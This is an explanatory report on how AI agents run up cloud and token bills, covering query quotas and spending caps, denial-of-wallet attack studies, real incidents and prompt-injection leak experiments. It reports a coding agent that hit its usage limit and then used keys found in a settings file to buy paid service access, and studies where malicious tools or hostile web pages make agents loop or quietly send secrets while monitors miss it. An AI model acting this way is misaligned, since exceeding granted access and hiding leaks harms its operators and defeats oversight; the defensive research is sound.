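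If a query's estimate is above the *maximum bytes billed* setting, the query fails and Google charges nothing. A limit of 1 TiB would have stopped each of RisingWave's queries, but it might not have stopped Tim's script, which could have reached the same total through many smaller queries. On clustered tables, the estimate is an upper bound, so the limit can also block a query that would have been cheap.

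Google provides this setting for agents built with its data analysis service. The example in Google Cloud's *Manage BigQuery costs for Conversational Analytics API agents* sets the limit at 100 MiB per query, and 10,000 queries of that size would cost about $6. Argo-Bench's limit was about 200 times higher, which was high enough to allow the $11.36 run.

### Daily quotas

A daily quota limits the total data read across queries, which a limit on single queries does not. BigQuery has one quota for each project, the unit in which Google groups a customer's resources, and another for each user. Google Cloud's *Create custom query quotas* lists defaults of 200 TiB a day for a project and no limit for a user. BigQuery checks the quota before it runs a query, so a project with 10 TB left cannot run an 11 TB query.

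Google Cloud (2025) notified customers that default project limits would begin on 1 September 2025, after Tim's bill. Swipe Insight's *BigQuery sets default on-demand query limit to 200TB per day* explains that new projects received the 200 TiB limit, while existing projects without a limit received one based on their recent peak use. Under the 200 TiB default, BigQuery would have refused RisingWave's first query, and Tim's script would have stopped at about $1,250, which is within the circuit breaker of $5,000 or less that he had asked for.

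But an agent that used the full default every day would still cost about $37,500 a month. The limit applies only to on-demand pricing and within one project, so a user can run the same query from another project that has quota left. Google Cloud calls the quotas a hard cap, but an older version of its *Create custom query quotas* described them as approximate.

Per-user quotas work poorly for agents. BigQuery treats a service account, which is an account for a program, as one user. If the shop's agent serves forty employees through a single service account, they share one quota, and one employee's long investigation can use it up. According to Google Cloud's *Controlling your BigQuery costs*, a customer also cannot set a different quota for a particular user or service account, so a quota low enough to limit the agent would restrict the analysts too.

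When a project's quota runs out, BigQuery stops working for everyone in the project until midnight Pacific Time. An agent that shares a project with the finance team can lock that team out for the rest of the day, so the quota limits spending but can interrupt service. Google advises giving a costly agent its own project and quota. Its example quota of 10 TiB a day would cost at most $62.50 a day.

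### Timeouts, step limits and spending caps

A *statement timeout* makes the database abandon any query that runs for too long. It protects a shared server well, because stopping a runaway query frees the processor for other queries. In PostgreSQL the timeout is off by default and a session can change its own value, so the software between the agent and the database has to block such changes.

Timeouts are much weaker protection against charges for scanned data. RisingWave's queries took 22 seconds, so a 30-second limit would have let all three through at nearly $3,200 each. Stopping a BigQuery query partway may not lower its price. A timeout also applies to one query at a time, and an agent can retry with a slightly different query.

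The host can limit the number of steps instead. Tomitsuka and colleagues ended each run after 500 model turns to stop agents that were looping without progress. In the token example, that limit would come too late, because the context would reach one million tokens, the most that Anthropic's current models accept, just before step 500. By then the loop would have cost about $2,000 without caching or $60 with it. A lower limit saves more money but also cuts off legitimate long tasks. A step limit also doesn't cap the cost of each step, and a single step can be a query over 500 TiB.

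A spending cap on the model vendor's account does not cover charges from the database provider. In Argo-Bench, such a cap would have missed 30% of the total cost across all runs, and 92% of the cost of the runs with GPT-6 Luna. A company therefore needs a cap on each account, or a program that adds up both charges while the agent works and stops the agent when the total reaches the budget.

The cap also has to be a *hard cap*, meaning that software outside the model stops the work when usage reaches the limit. A budget alert only sends a message, such as the email Google sends when spending passes a chosen threshold. In *How a 4-Hour Overnight Fine-Tune for My Boyfriend Became a £11,550 Google Cloud Bill*, a student describes setting an alert at £5 before training a model overnight, with no agent involved. The job continued past the threshold, and the warning email arrived several hours after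 the student had found the charge. Even a prompt alert needs someone awake to read it, and RisingWave's bill came from about a minute of query time.

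## Experiments on exhausting an agent's resources

In a denial-of-wallet attack, the attacker sets off work that the victim has to pay for. The idea predates AI agents. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers first formalised it for serverless computing, a cloud service that charges by use. An attacker can target an agent without the victim's password or access to their account by influencing something the agent relies on, such as a tool, so that the agent takes more steps or processes more text than the task needs.

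If the victim has no spending limit, the bill keeps growing. If there is a limit, the agent eventually reaches it and stops, so the attack interrupts the service instead.

Several experiments published in 2026 measured how much an attack can increase the resources an agent uses on a task. Their headline figures range from 142 times to more than 14,000 times, but the experiments measured different quantities and used different baselines.

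### Why a limit on one answer does not limit a task

Developers can cap the length of a single model output. But an agent produces a new output at every step, so a task with *n* steps can produce up to *n* times the cap.

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) capped each output at 16,384 tokens. Earlier attacks that made a model write one very long answer could not exceed such a cap. Zhou and colleagues spread the extra text over several tool calls, and the agents wrote an average of 57,000 to 90,000 tokens per request, depending on the model and the set of tasks, without any single output exceeding the cap.

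Zhou and colleagues counted only output tokens, so their figures leave out the cost of processing the extra text again at each later step.

### How much the attacks added

Zhou and colleagues tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 464 requests from two collections of tool-use tasks, ToolBench and BFCL. Each request needed one tool, provided by a server that the attacker controlled. The baseline was the same request with an honest version of the tool.

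The largest increase was 658-fold, in Mistral Large, which normally wrote 87 tokens per BFCL request but wrote 57,255 under attack. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, that would raise the cost of a request from about a third of a cent to $2.29.

The multiple depends heavily on how many tokens a model normally writes. Seed-32B had the smallest multiple, 65.5 on ToolBench, because it normally wrote 1,298 tokens per request. Under attack it wrote 85,037, far more than Mistral Large. The number of tokens is therefore more useful than the multiple to an organisation estimating its possible losses.

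Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, added 14 malicious tools to an agent's existing set and compared its total input and output tokens with and without them. A general-purpose agent with 100 ordinary tools answered science questions, competition mathematics problems and short programming exercises. Across six models, its token use rose by up to 14.6 times when the malicious tools were added.

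The increase was much larger for Qwen-Code, a coding agent that Lee and colleagues tested with five models. With MiniMax-M2, the average problem took 45,900 tokens and 82 seconds without the malicious tools, and 6.5 million tokens and nearly 38 minutes with them. This 142-fold increase in tokens is the study's headline result. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the increase was only 5.5-fold.

The coding test used only seven problems, and a few extreme cases dominate the averages. GLM-4.6 used 123 million tokens on one problem, about half its total for all seven. The researchers had to stop some runs that never finished. If nearly all the tokens were input, GLM-4.6's average of 33.8 million tokens per problem would cost about $270 at Fable 5.2's input price without caching, or at least $6.76 with caching.

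Zhang and colleagues report the highest multiple, 14,293, from 243 runs with six families of models, including GPT-4o and Llama. Their baseline is the input to the first model call in the same session, whereas the other two studies compare an attacked run with an ordinary one. A first call may contain little more than a short question, so any session with several steps scores well above 1. The highest multiple came from Mistral Large, whose ordinary sessions had a median multiple of 24.

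Zhang and colleagues could calculate the cost of 69 attacked sessions and nine ordinary ones. The attacked sessions cost 82 cents on average and $3.40 at most, while the ordinary ones cost 1.4 cents on average and 2.5 cents at most. The ordinary sessions involved a different task, so the attack may not explain the whole difference.

In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues compared attacked and ordinary sessions with the same four steps. The attacked sessions cost between 0.88 and 1.31 times as much, which suggests that most of the extra cost in the main experiment came from making sessions longer. Some sessions ended early without any defence. With Llama-3.3-70B, for example, every run of the most direct attack stopped within two turns.

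Even the most expensive of these sessions would not hurt a company much by itself, but a compromised tool can affect every task that uses it. At the averages above, a company running 10,000 such tasks a day would pay $8,200 a day instead of $140.

An organisation that runs its own models loses computing capacity instead. When Zhou and colleagues ran an ordinary workload on the same machine as the attacked agents, the workload's speed fell by about half on average and by 66% in the worst case. The energy that Llama-3.3-70B used on the ToolBench tasks rose from 5.6 to 3,159 watt-hours.

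### Why a correct answer can hide the waste

An agent may do a lot of unnecessary work and still give the right answer. The user sees only the answer, and a company that measures its agent by the share of tasks completed will notice nothing unusual.

In Zhou and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.3-70B completed 98.1% of the ToolBench tasks with the honest tools. Under attack, 96.2% of runs both wasted tokens as the attacker intended and ended in a correct answer. The gap was wider for other models, such as a DeepSeek version of Llama, for which the figures on BFCL were 95.4% and 76.3%. *OTora* reports a similar effect in shopping, email and operating-system agents, which used up to ten times as many reasoning tokens with almost no loss of accuracy.

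Lee and colleagues found that the effect on accuracy depended on the task. On the science questions, most models stayed close to their normal accuracy while using 2.5 to 10.8 times as many tokens. On the programming exercises, three models fell below 10% accuracy. The researchers suggest that code needs repeated checking, which gives a malicious tool more chances to divert the agent or make it spoil a correct solution. A company would probably notice failures on that scale. *DeLoop* (2026) found that runs with accidental loops also fail more often, so those loops are easier to notice too.

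Software designed to detect attacks did little better than a check of the final answer. Zhou and colleagues asked the models to watch for suspicious behaviour in their own work, and had two safety models review the full record of each run. These monitors flagged fewer than 3% of the attacked runs. The safety models look for harmful content, but the wasted text was harmless and appeared to be part of the task. A filter for unusual wording also failed, because by its measure the malicious tools' text was no more unusual than ordinary tool descriptions.

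Lee and colleagues tried to make the models less wordy by blocking 15 words associated with hesitation, such as "wait" and "however". GLM-4.7 still used 13 times as many tokens on the programming exercises. The malicious tools had increased the number of calls, which shorter reasoning at each step did not reduce.

### Running out of memory or disk space

An attack can also stop an agent without running up a large token bill. In *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (USENIX Security 2026), Luo, Dai and colleagues looked for ways to exhaust the memory or disk of the computer that runs the agent. Their attacker is an ordinary user who can send the agent requests but controls none of its tools.

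The researchers ran an automated tester against 20 open-source agents, all using GPT-4.1. It found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of them, and 15 of the flaws have since received CVE numbers, the public identifiers for security flaws. The researchers tested whether the agent stopped responding, so the study doesn't report how many times higher the attacks drove costs. Larger servers would take longer to fill than the test machines, which had the minimum hardware each agent's developers specified, or 4 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk if the developers gave no figure.

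One of the flaws involved only reading a database. The agent kept every query result in memory until the session ended, so a user could fill the memory by continuing to run queries. By default, the agent did not send old results back to the model, so the model's context limit never ended the session. A cap on tokens would have missed most of the growth in memory use for the same reason.

Another agent could download files, with a 30-second limit on each download and a limit on the number of turns in a session. It kept the files after each session ended, so a user could stay within both limits and still fill the disk over many sessions. The agent needed only read access to the remote files because it saved the copies to its own disk.

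Developers usually responded by limiting size, time and storage. AutoGPT now allows 100 MB per download and 1 GB per working folder, and deletes the folder after each task. Luo and colleagues consider these measures effective but warn that strict limits could prevent an agent from downloading all the papers it needs for a literature review. They did not measure how often this happens.

### Caps on tokens, steps and spending

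Zhou and colleagues also tried capping the total tokens and the number of tool calls in a session. They found that the caps limit the cost but do not stop the attack, because the malicious tool adapts and uses as much of the allowance as it can.

A cap on output tokens per request may be enough to protect whoever pays the bill. The highest average in the study without an attack was 1,298 output tokens per request. A cap of 5,000 is almost four times that, yet it would cut the waste in a 57,255-token run by more than 90%. But the study's requests needed only one tool each. When legitimate tasks vary more in length, a cap that stops attacks is more likely to stop useful work too.

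Zhang and colleagues measured this trade-off. They placed four limits in the host, which controls calls to the model. The limits cover the amount of text sent to the model, how fast that text grows, the number of tool calls, and the total cost. If a session exceeds any of them, the host stops calling the model.

The researchers replayed records of 41 attacks against strict, moderate and relaxed settings of these limits, and every setting stopped all 41. The check on growth usually acted first. Recorded attacks cannot adapt, so the researchers also built seven sequences using knowledge of the thresholds. Under the moderate settings, which allow 10 cents per session, none cost more than 10.5 cents. The limits stopped 23 of 25 live attack sessions, and the model provider rejected the other two because the requests were too large.

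Some of the limits also stopped legitimate work:

- The moderate check on growth interrupted only 2 of 1,050 ordinary runs.
- The moderate limit of five consecutive tool turns interrupted all 60 legitimate tasks that needed 8 to 12 steps.
- Once the researchers relaxed that limit for sessions whose context was growing normally, it interrupted none of the 60, but the 10-cent spending cap still stopped seven.

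The spending cap did worse in a separate test of 24 longer tasks, where the researchers turned off the other three limits. The agent completed 13 tasks under the fixed 10-cent cap. Nine of the others reached the cap after passing nine of their ten milestones, so the company would have paid about 10 cents for each and received no answer. The agent completed 22 tasks when the host could release up to 16 cents as the agent passed milestones. Zhang and colleagues caution that the improvement may be due to the larger budget and not to the milestones.

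The attacked sessions in the main experiment cost an average of 82 cents, so even the 16-cent limit would have prevented most of the loss. A cap can be useful even if it is well above the normal cost of a task.

The host can also reduce the cost of each step by removing old tool results from the context. In another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, keeping all the results cost 21% to 36% more than deleting or shortening them. But on tasks whose later steps depended on earlier results, the agent completed only 2 of 12 when the host deleted old results. When the host wrote short summaries instead, the agent completed 10 with one provider's model and 11 with another's.

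### Budgets for each part of a task

In *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), the host splits a task into subtasks before the agent starts and gives each a single token allowance based on how much similar work has needed in the past. All model and tool calls pass through a gateway, a program outside the model that sets aside enough tokens for each model call and refuses the call if the allowance can't cover it. The agent cannot get a new allowance by retrying or changing its plan. The host also reserves 10% of the total budget for up to three attempts to recover an interrupted subtask.

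Chen and colleagues tested this on 127 simulated customer service tasks in areas such as airlines, retail and banking. They compared it with an agent that had the same subtasks but no budgets. With Qwen3.8-Flash, the agent without budgets used an average of 179,000 tokens per task when it was not under attack. The table gives the results for the strongest version of each attack. "Excess removed" is the share of the attack's extra tokens that the budgets prevented.

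| Attack | Tokens without budgets | Tokens with budgets | Excess removed | Effect of budgets on task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversized tool result | 913,000 | 211,000 | 96% | 3 percentage points lower |
| Unneeded text that stays in the context | 275,000 | 213,000 | 65% | From 57% to 43% |
| Repeated false errors | 218,000 | 207,000 | 29% | From 43% to 48% |

The budgets worked best against the attack that used the most resources. A budget has to allow for normal variation between tasks, so an attack that increases resource use by only a fifth can mostly stay within it.

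Without an attack, the budgets had little effect on legitimate work. Using Qwen, the agent completed 76% of tasks with or without budgets. Using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it completed 86% with budgets and 83% without. Results in individual areas varied by up to ten percentage points, but each area had at most 45 tasks, so this was a difference of only a few tasks.

Removing the reserve for recovery reduced the task success rate across all strengths of the oversized-result attack from 64% to 23%. Cutting off an agent when it reaches its allowance saves money, but the attacker may still prevent the agent from finishing its work.

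This defence requires the host to know the subtasks in advance and be able to check when each is complete. That is practical for a routine airline booking but harder for an investigation such as the refund question, where each result determines the next query.

### What carries over to real deployments

None of these studies tests whether withholding write permission changes the cost of an attack. Lee and colleagues' coding agent could write files and run commands, and they suggest that its wider range of tools made the loops worse. Their largest figures may therefore overstate the risk for an agent that can only read. Chen and colleagues' customer service agents could also make changes. The closest evidence for read-only agents is Zhang and colleagues' tests with a document search tool and the database flaw that Luo and colleagues found. Both show that an attack does not need write access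 to the data source.

The attacker's position matters more. The attacker had to control a tool or its results to achieve the largest token increases. Zhou and colleagues assumed a malicious tool server, and Lee and colleagues assumed that someone had installed malicious tools alongside the ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues mostly assumed that an attacker had taken over the results of a service the organisation already trusted. A stranger who fills in a refund form has much less influence, because they can't respond to each new tool call.

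In a small test, Zhang and colleagues added 400 tokens of padding to the first page that a document search returned. The agent still read the usual three pages and gave the right answer, but it processed the padding in each of the next three model calls. That added about 1,200 input tokens, which would cost about one cent at Fable 5.2's uncached price. Chen and colleagues' oversized tool result did far more damage with a single insertion of up to 512 KiB. A stranger might do similar damage through a form that accepted that much text, but a limit on the size of tool results would prevent it.

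The test setups also differ from commercial products. Zhou and colleagues used a simulator with fixed tool results, and Lee and colleagues avoided commercial models because attacking them might break the vendors' terms. Zhang and colleagues used commercial services, but mostly with older models such as GPT-4o. None of the studies tested Fable 5.2 or GPT-6, so it is unclear how easily an attacker could prolong a task with those models.

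Most of the largest increases occurred without tight limits on the whole task. Lee and colleagues allowed 1,000 turns per session and did not test stricter limits. LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, stops an agent after 25 steps by default, according to *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026). A similar limit would have ended the longest runs much earlier.

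Not every developer sets such a limit. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes a scan of agent code that found 47 cases of retries, tool calls or conversations between agents without a proper bound, including one in a sample virtual assistant published by Nvidia. Zhang and colleagues examined the full code of 95 public projects for MCP servers and their connections. Of these, 17 had at least one of their four kinds of limit, and only one limited cost.

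That count does not show how many organisations are unprotected, because a company may set its limits in the host or in its deployment settings. Zhang and colleagues reported the problem to the maintainers of MCP's Python software kit, who closed the report and replied that the host application is responsible for limiting how much of a tool's output goes back to the model.

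## Reported cases of runaway agent spending

Most reported cases of runaway spending by AI agents outside the laboratory involve no attacker. Typically, the agent gets into a *runaway loop*, repeating calls without getting closer to finishing its task. Most of the agents in these reports had write access as well as read access, so restricting them to read-only access would have helped only if the spending required write access.

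### A ledger agent and a $50,000 bill

A global financial services company used an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger and gave it read and write access to its internal billing databases. When the agent came across a corrupted null value (a damaged marker for an empty field), the tool it called to format the record failed, and the agent kept trying to fix the problem. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 calls to paid services, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions.

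The case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. Pogorelec (2026) covered it in a news story, *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. The details above are from Churchill (2026), *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. Churchill does not name the company or explain how it noticed the loop.

The figures work out to about $3.33 per call, enough to buy about 417,000 tokens of input at Fable 5.2's uncached price or to scan about half a tebibyte in BigQuery. The agent averaged more than four calls a second, so it probably made many at once. Churchill does not identify the services, so the money may have been spent on model use, queries or something else.

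The loop probably did not depend on write permission. The agent had to read the record, call the formatting tool and retry after an error, all of which a read-only agent could have done. A read-only account would have blocked any attempted correction that involved a write, but the agent might have treated the refusal as another error to work around. Churchill agrees that an agent limited to proposing corrections would still have wasted some calls.

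It is less clear whether read-only access would have prevented the disruption. Churchill plausibly blames the agent's ability to write to live financial systems, but thousands of reads can also slow a database for other users. Read-only access would have stopped the agent from changing live records, and it would have been enough for the task if a person applied the corrections.

A hard cap would have done more to limit the bill. If the agent spent at an even pace, a $500 limit on the task would have stopped it after about 150 calls, within the first 36 seconds. With only an alert at $500, the agent would have kept spending more than $800 a minute until someone responded. Churchill also argues that adversarial testing could not have caught the fault, because there was no adversary. An ordinary test with a damaged record might have caught it, though.

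### A network scan on rented servers

In May 2026, a user asked an agent to join and index DN42, a hobbyist network whose members practise the techniques used to run the internet's backbone. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, by DN42 member Lan Tian (2026), describes what followed.

The agent first contacted DN42's administrators to ask them to register it, because its instructions prevented it from writing code in git repositories, the shared file stores that developers use. But its user had given it an Amazon Web Services (AWS) key that let it rent servers.

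The spending had no single cause. The agent rented servers for a task with no obvious end. Lan Tian's account includes a calculation for scanning fd00::/8, a block of 2^120 addresses, which is far too many for any number of servers to try one by one. DN42's members may also have added to the cost. Lan Tian describes attempts to waste the agent's outgoing AWS traffic and to trap the agent with tarpits, which are designed to keep a program busy as long as possible.

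The operator shut the agent down after 24 hours and received a bill for $6,531.30, about $270 an hour. DN42's members had noticed the agent on the first day because it had posted its request in public. Within 90 minutes of the first message about it in their chat, one said that an agent like this still needs a person watching it.

Read-only access to AWS would have prevented the server charges, because renting a server changes the account. An agent with read-only access to DN42 could still have run the scan, since scanning a network doesn't change it. The agent's instructions restricted writing in code repositories, which had nothing to do with the spending.

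### Balances that refill themselves

According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, found that a session with a coding agent had cost $1,000. Jenkins had been using the agent over a weekend, continued from a phone at dinner, and saw the cost there on a usage dashboard. Jenkins pays for tokens from a prepaid balance, which was set to add $1,000 from a card whenever it ran out.

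This was more a long conversation whose cost nobody was tracking than a runaway loop. Jenkins attributes the waste to using expensive models for simple work, to the agent's own mistakes, and to exchanges that drifted from the original aim. Withholding write permission would have made the coding task impossible and would not have lowered the price of tokens. A prepaid balance is normally a hard cap because the agent has to stop when the money runs out, but the automatic refill removed that cap. Maxio's staff have spending limits and need approval to exceed them, but Jenkins had no limit.

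Lichtenberg also mentions that Uber reportedly used up its 2026 budget for AI coding within four months, and that Amazon reportedly spent $500 million on AI in one month after giving staff access without usage caps. These are company-wide totals, so they are weak evidence of what one agent can spend.

*My codex session hit its subscription limit* (dev112, 2026) describes a much better documented case involving Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In July 2026, dev112 split a large image and video analysis job across ten Codex sessions and told each to keep working until its batch was complete. The sessions ran under a subscription with a usage limit. They could read and write files and run programs in the working folder, which also held a working application's settings file with keys for OpenAI's and Google's paid services.

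One session reached the subscription limit, then wrote scripts that used the keys to continue the work through the paid services. On 19 July these scripts made 1,917 requests to OpenAI and used 62.2 million tokens, which cost about $453. The session also used Google's service, but dev112 could not separate those charges from the application's normal use.

The developer found the charges on OpenAI's billing dashboard. Codex's log did not record them because the scripts ran as separate programs and contacted the services directly. OpenAI charged the developer's card three times during the incident, for a total of $329.25. The organisation's bill for July came to $812.47 despite a monthly spending limit of $600, and dev112 concluded that the limit had worked as a notification.

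To spend the money in this way, the session had to read the settings file and be able to write files or run programs. A read-only grant covering the whole folder would have exposed the same keys, and an agent with a web tool might then have used them without writing a file. As another forum user wrote, Codex's access to the key was "effectively treated as authority to incur cost".

dev112 had forbidden the sessions to use ChatGPT's website but had not mentioned the paid services, and now recommends an explicit ban on them in the agent's instructions. The marketing data company Improvado had a similar incident that suggests such a ban is weak protection. One of its agents found a working key in a local settings file and spent $1,768 in a night. The key had no cap, and the only safeguard the company had built was the prompt. Improvado concluded that an agent that is unreliable at completing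 tasks will also be unreliable at obeying restrictions.

### The three $47,000 loops

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a review of incidents by Cyera, lists three separate loops that each cost $47,000: one in a research pipeline built with LangChain (a toolkit for building agents), one in a multi-agent system, and one in a data enrichment job (which adds details from outside sources to existing records) that made 2.3 million calls over a weekend. The review gives no source for any of the three.

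The LangChain pipeline case and the multi-agent system case are almost certainly the same event. In 2025 a company called GetOnStack published an account of four LangChain agents that helped users research market data. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) summarises it. One agent asked another for help, the other asked for clarification, and the exchange ran for 11 days before the team noticed. *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, a condensed republication by Data Party THU, describes the system on the same page as both a LangChain research pipeline and a multi-agent system.

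The story changed as other writers repeated it. In *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, Anhaia traces it from a Medium post to a November 2025 article in *Tech Startups*, and notes that only the article gives the four agents separate roles. Anhaia also quotes a message between two of the agents that is missing from ZenML's summary. In *How an AI Agent Ran Up a $47,000 Bill in 11 Days*, Carpenter (2026) dates the loop itself to November 2025 and calls it a retry loop, although the agents were asking each other questions. Someone who read two of these versions could easily mistake them for separate incidents.

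The original figures do not add up either. GetOnStack reported costs of $127 in the first week, $891 in the second, $6,240 in the third and $18,400 in the fourth. These total $25,658, more than $21,000 short of the reported $47,000. An 11-day loop that ended in the fourth week would fall within the last two weeks, when the system cost $24,640. ZenML warns that the post also promotes a product, since GetOnStack was developing a platform with built-in cost limits for such systems. The loop may well have happened, but GetOnStack had a reason to make it sound expensive.

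No other published account of the data enrichment job has turned up. Its numbers are plausible, because $47,000 for 2.3 million calls is about two cents each, a reasonable price for looking up a business record. But there is reason to doubt the report, because its total is identical to that of the other two entries, which describe the same event. Cyera's three loops therefore represent one traceable event and one unconfirmed report.

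GetOnStack's agents were gathering market data, which should require little or no write access. The loop consisted of messages between agents, and each message used more tokens, so giving the agents read-only access to their data sources would not have stopped it. Limiting the number of messages in a conversation would have stopped it. If the enrichment job happened as described, the agent would have needed write permission to save its results, but the charges would have come from the lookups.

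### No large query bill from a read-only agent

No published report describes a strictly read-only agent running up a large bill for database queries. A few cases come close.

In late April, a developer told Claude to check open pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub every 30 minutes and summarise any activity, a task that involved only reading. According to AI Productivity's *One Unattended Claude Loop Cost a Developer $6,000 Overnight*, the command ran 46 times over 26 hours on an expensive model. A second session, a long analysis left open in the background, added to the cost. The total reached $6,000 before the developer worked out what had happened from the session logs.

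Withholding write permission would not have reduced the cost of the pull request checks. But the charges were for model use, not queries, and the article does not divide them between the two sessions. Its timing is also imprecise, since 26 hours is longer than the night it describes. DevToolPicks' *AI Agents Are Burning Through Bills Overnight* quotes the developer as saying the money was spent "overnight with one command", which omits the second session.

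DevToolPicks also lists a LangChain agent that made 14,000 redundant tool calls and cost $437. The agent was supposed to process 1,200 documents, but it kept listing the files in the same folder until a token quota stopped it. Listing files changes nothing, so a read-only agent could have done the same.

In another case, the company paid directly for the data. In *We Made Our AI Agents Cost-Aware and They Got Better*, Gündüz (2026) describes a sales agent at the software company HockeyStack that made hundreds of paid lookups in a single run to collect phone numbers, emails and job postings for companies that were no longer customers. Gündüz does not give the cost. The waste came entirely from reading, although the system was not read-only, since the company's agents can also add data to customer records.

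In *Agent pushed me into extreme and unintended API charges*, a user of the coding service Replit reports nearly 90,000 calls to a paid outside service. The user had received no usage alerts and needed extensive testing to find the cause. Another user replied that the outside provider should have sent the alerts, because Replit's agent has no information about the calls' cost or limits.

The claim that a read-only agent can cause a large query bill therefore rests on published prices, the bills that Tim and RisingWave Labs received without using an agent, and experiments with much smaller databases. This evidence shows that an agent could cause such a bill, but not whether one ever has or how often it happens.

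The lack of a reported case is only weak evidence that the risk is small. Companies have little reason to publish embarrassing bills, and existing reports seldom list an agent's permissions or separate query charges from model charges. There is better evidence for the narrower claim that withholding write permission does not limit what an agent spends on tokens and paid lookups.

### When a leak becomes a bill

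Read access can also lead to a bill indirectly, if an agent reads a credential for an AI service and someone else obtains it. In the Codex case, the agent used the keys itself, and the spending was for the developer's own project. A thief can use a stolen key for anything or sell access to it.

Google's threat intelligence group and Mandiant call this *LLMjacking*. Markovic (2026) reports in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* that Mandiant responded to several such incidents in 2026, at companies in finance, retail, technology and transport. Some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a day, and some bills reached $1 million before the attackers lost access. In one case, an attacker made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, costing the victim nearly $1 million in tokens. That is almost $2 per call and about $125,000 an hour, more than twice what Mandiant's ledger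 agent spent in an hour.

Thieves can use so much because they resell access. One underground service, Jet Night, offers unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google's researchers believe the service can make a profit only with stolen keys. The security research group Unit 42 describes a similar grey market and notes that victims may not discover a theft until the next bill.

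Small organisations are also at risk. KPMG describes a three-person development team in Mexico whose Google Cloud key was stolen. The team normally paid $180 a month, but the thieves ran up more than $82,000 in charges for Gemini models in 48 hours.

None of these accounts traces a stolen key to an agent that leaked it. Markovic reports that attackers most often got in with a stolen cloud credential, and that one group collected keys from public code repositories. Mandiant responded to attacks by a group that stole credentials for AI services and also used prompt injection to manipulate coding assistants, but it does not say that an assistant leaked the keys. Experiments have shown agents repeating credentials they had read earlier, so an agent could realistically leak a key that attackers then use to run up charges, even without a documented case.

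Read-only access would not prevent this theft, because reading a key is enough to copy it. Limits on the agent's steps or tokens would not help either, since the thief uses the key without the agent. dev112 recommends keeping keys where agents cannot read them and giving each key its own budget with the provider. A budget limits the charges, but a thief can still use it up. In one case Markovic reports, an attacker sold a company's AI access through a resale service, using up the company's quotas.

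## Experiments on data leaks and on defences against them

In a laboratory, researchers can test whether hostile text makes an agent reveal private data and which defences prevent it. They can rarely answer either question from incident reports. The measured success rates of these attacks vary widely with the model, the wording of the attack and what the researchers count as a success.

### How a leak test works

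A leak test starts with a made-up secret, often called a *canary*, such as a password that opens nothing. Researchers put the canary where the agent can read it, then give the agent an ordinary task that involves outside text, such as summarising a web page. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) gave their agent mock tools that only recorded what it tried to send, so nothing left the computer.

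Each test used two versions of the page, one clean and one containing hostile instructions. An attack counted as successful only if the agent kept the secret after reading the clean page and leaked it after reading the hostile one. Without this comparison, the results might have included leaks that the attack didn't cause.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a leak. Checking the agent's reply is easy but can miss leaks, because an agent can send a secret through a tool and then give the user a harmless summary. Lan and colleagues therefore measured network traffic, using a server standing in for the attacker's to record every request it received.

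### Leaks that the reply does not show

Lan and colleagues built their agent on Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now old open-weight model, and asked it to summarise web pages that contained hostile instructions. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs (88%). It never did so in 120 runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the reply gave no sign of the attack, so anyone checking only the replies would have missed nearly all of them.

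The 88% figure includes any request that reached the server, even one without recognisable private data. The first request contained sensitive data 96.7% of the time when the attack aimed to send the secret in one piece, and 26.3% of the time when it aimed to split the secret over several requests. Each type made up half the runs, so the average is about 61%. For split secrets, the paper gives a lower rate for the first three requests (15.8%) than for the first alone, which must be an error because the first three include the first.

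The set-up favoured the attacker because the secret was already in the agent's context, and the standing instructions explained how to use the tools but did not forbid sharing anything. The experiment is good evidence that a leak can be invisible to the user, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often a well-built product would leak.

### The same leak in different words

Rahman and Kim gave their agent an explicit rule to send the secret only to one trusted address. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and four small open-weight models, all of which were old by late 2026.

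GPT-4o did not leak the secret in any of 200 runs covering ten kinds of openly worded attack, while GPT-4o mini leaked it in 10% of runs and Llama 3.1 in 19.5%. In a second set of attacks, the hostile text was reworded to make sending the secret look like a routine part of the task. GPT-4o leaked in 40% of these runs, including every run with two of the wordings. The rate for Google's Gemma 2 rose from 22% to 86%. Mistral 7B, which had leaked the most of the six models under the first set, was the only one whose rate barely changed, from 26% to 27.5%.

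Small changes in wording had large effects. When the researchers paraphrased one successful attack five times, the success rates against GPT-4o ranged from 0% to 100%, with an average of 52%. Thirteen new pages based on other ideas failed in all 130 runs. The average success rate in such a test therefore depends on which wordings the researchers happened to choose, and a model that scores 0% on a fixed list may still be easy to attack.

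The researchers also tried several of the attacks on ChatGPT. It did not leak data in any of 48 valid trials, although some of the same attacks had succeeded every time against GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. The researchers could not tell whether a filter, different instructions or a different model explained the difference. With so few trials, the true leak rate could still be as high as 7.4%. The trials also covered only leaks in the reply, not leaks through a connected service.

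### Several agents around one database

In these two experiments, the secret was already in the context. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker could get an agent to fetch private data from a database with working access controls.

In the system, one agent coordinates two others, one that queries an employee database and one that sends email. The database has a public table and a private one that contains social security numbers. The agents can read the private table only when a privileged user is asking. The attacker isn't a privileged user but can get text into the public table, perhaps as a junior employee or as a customer whose complaint the company files there.

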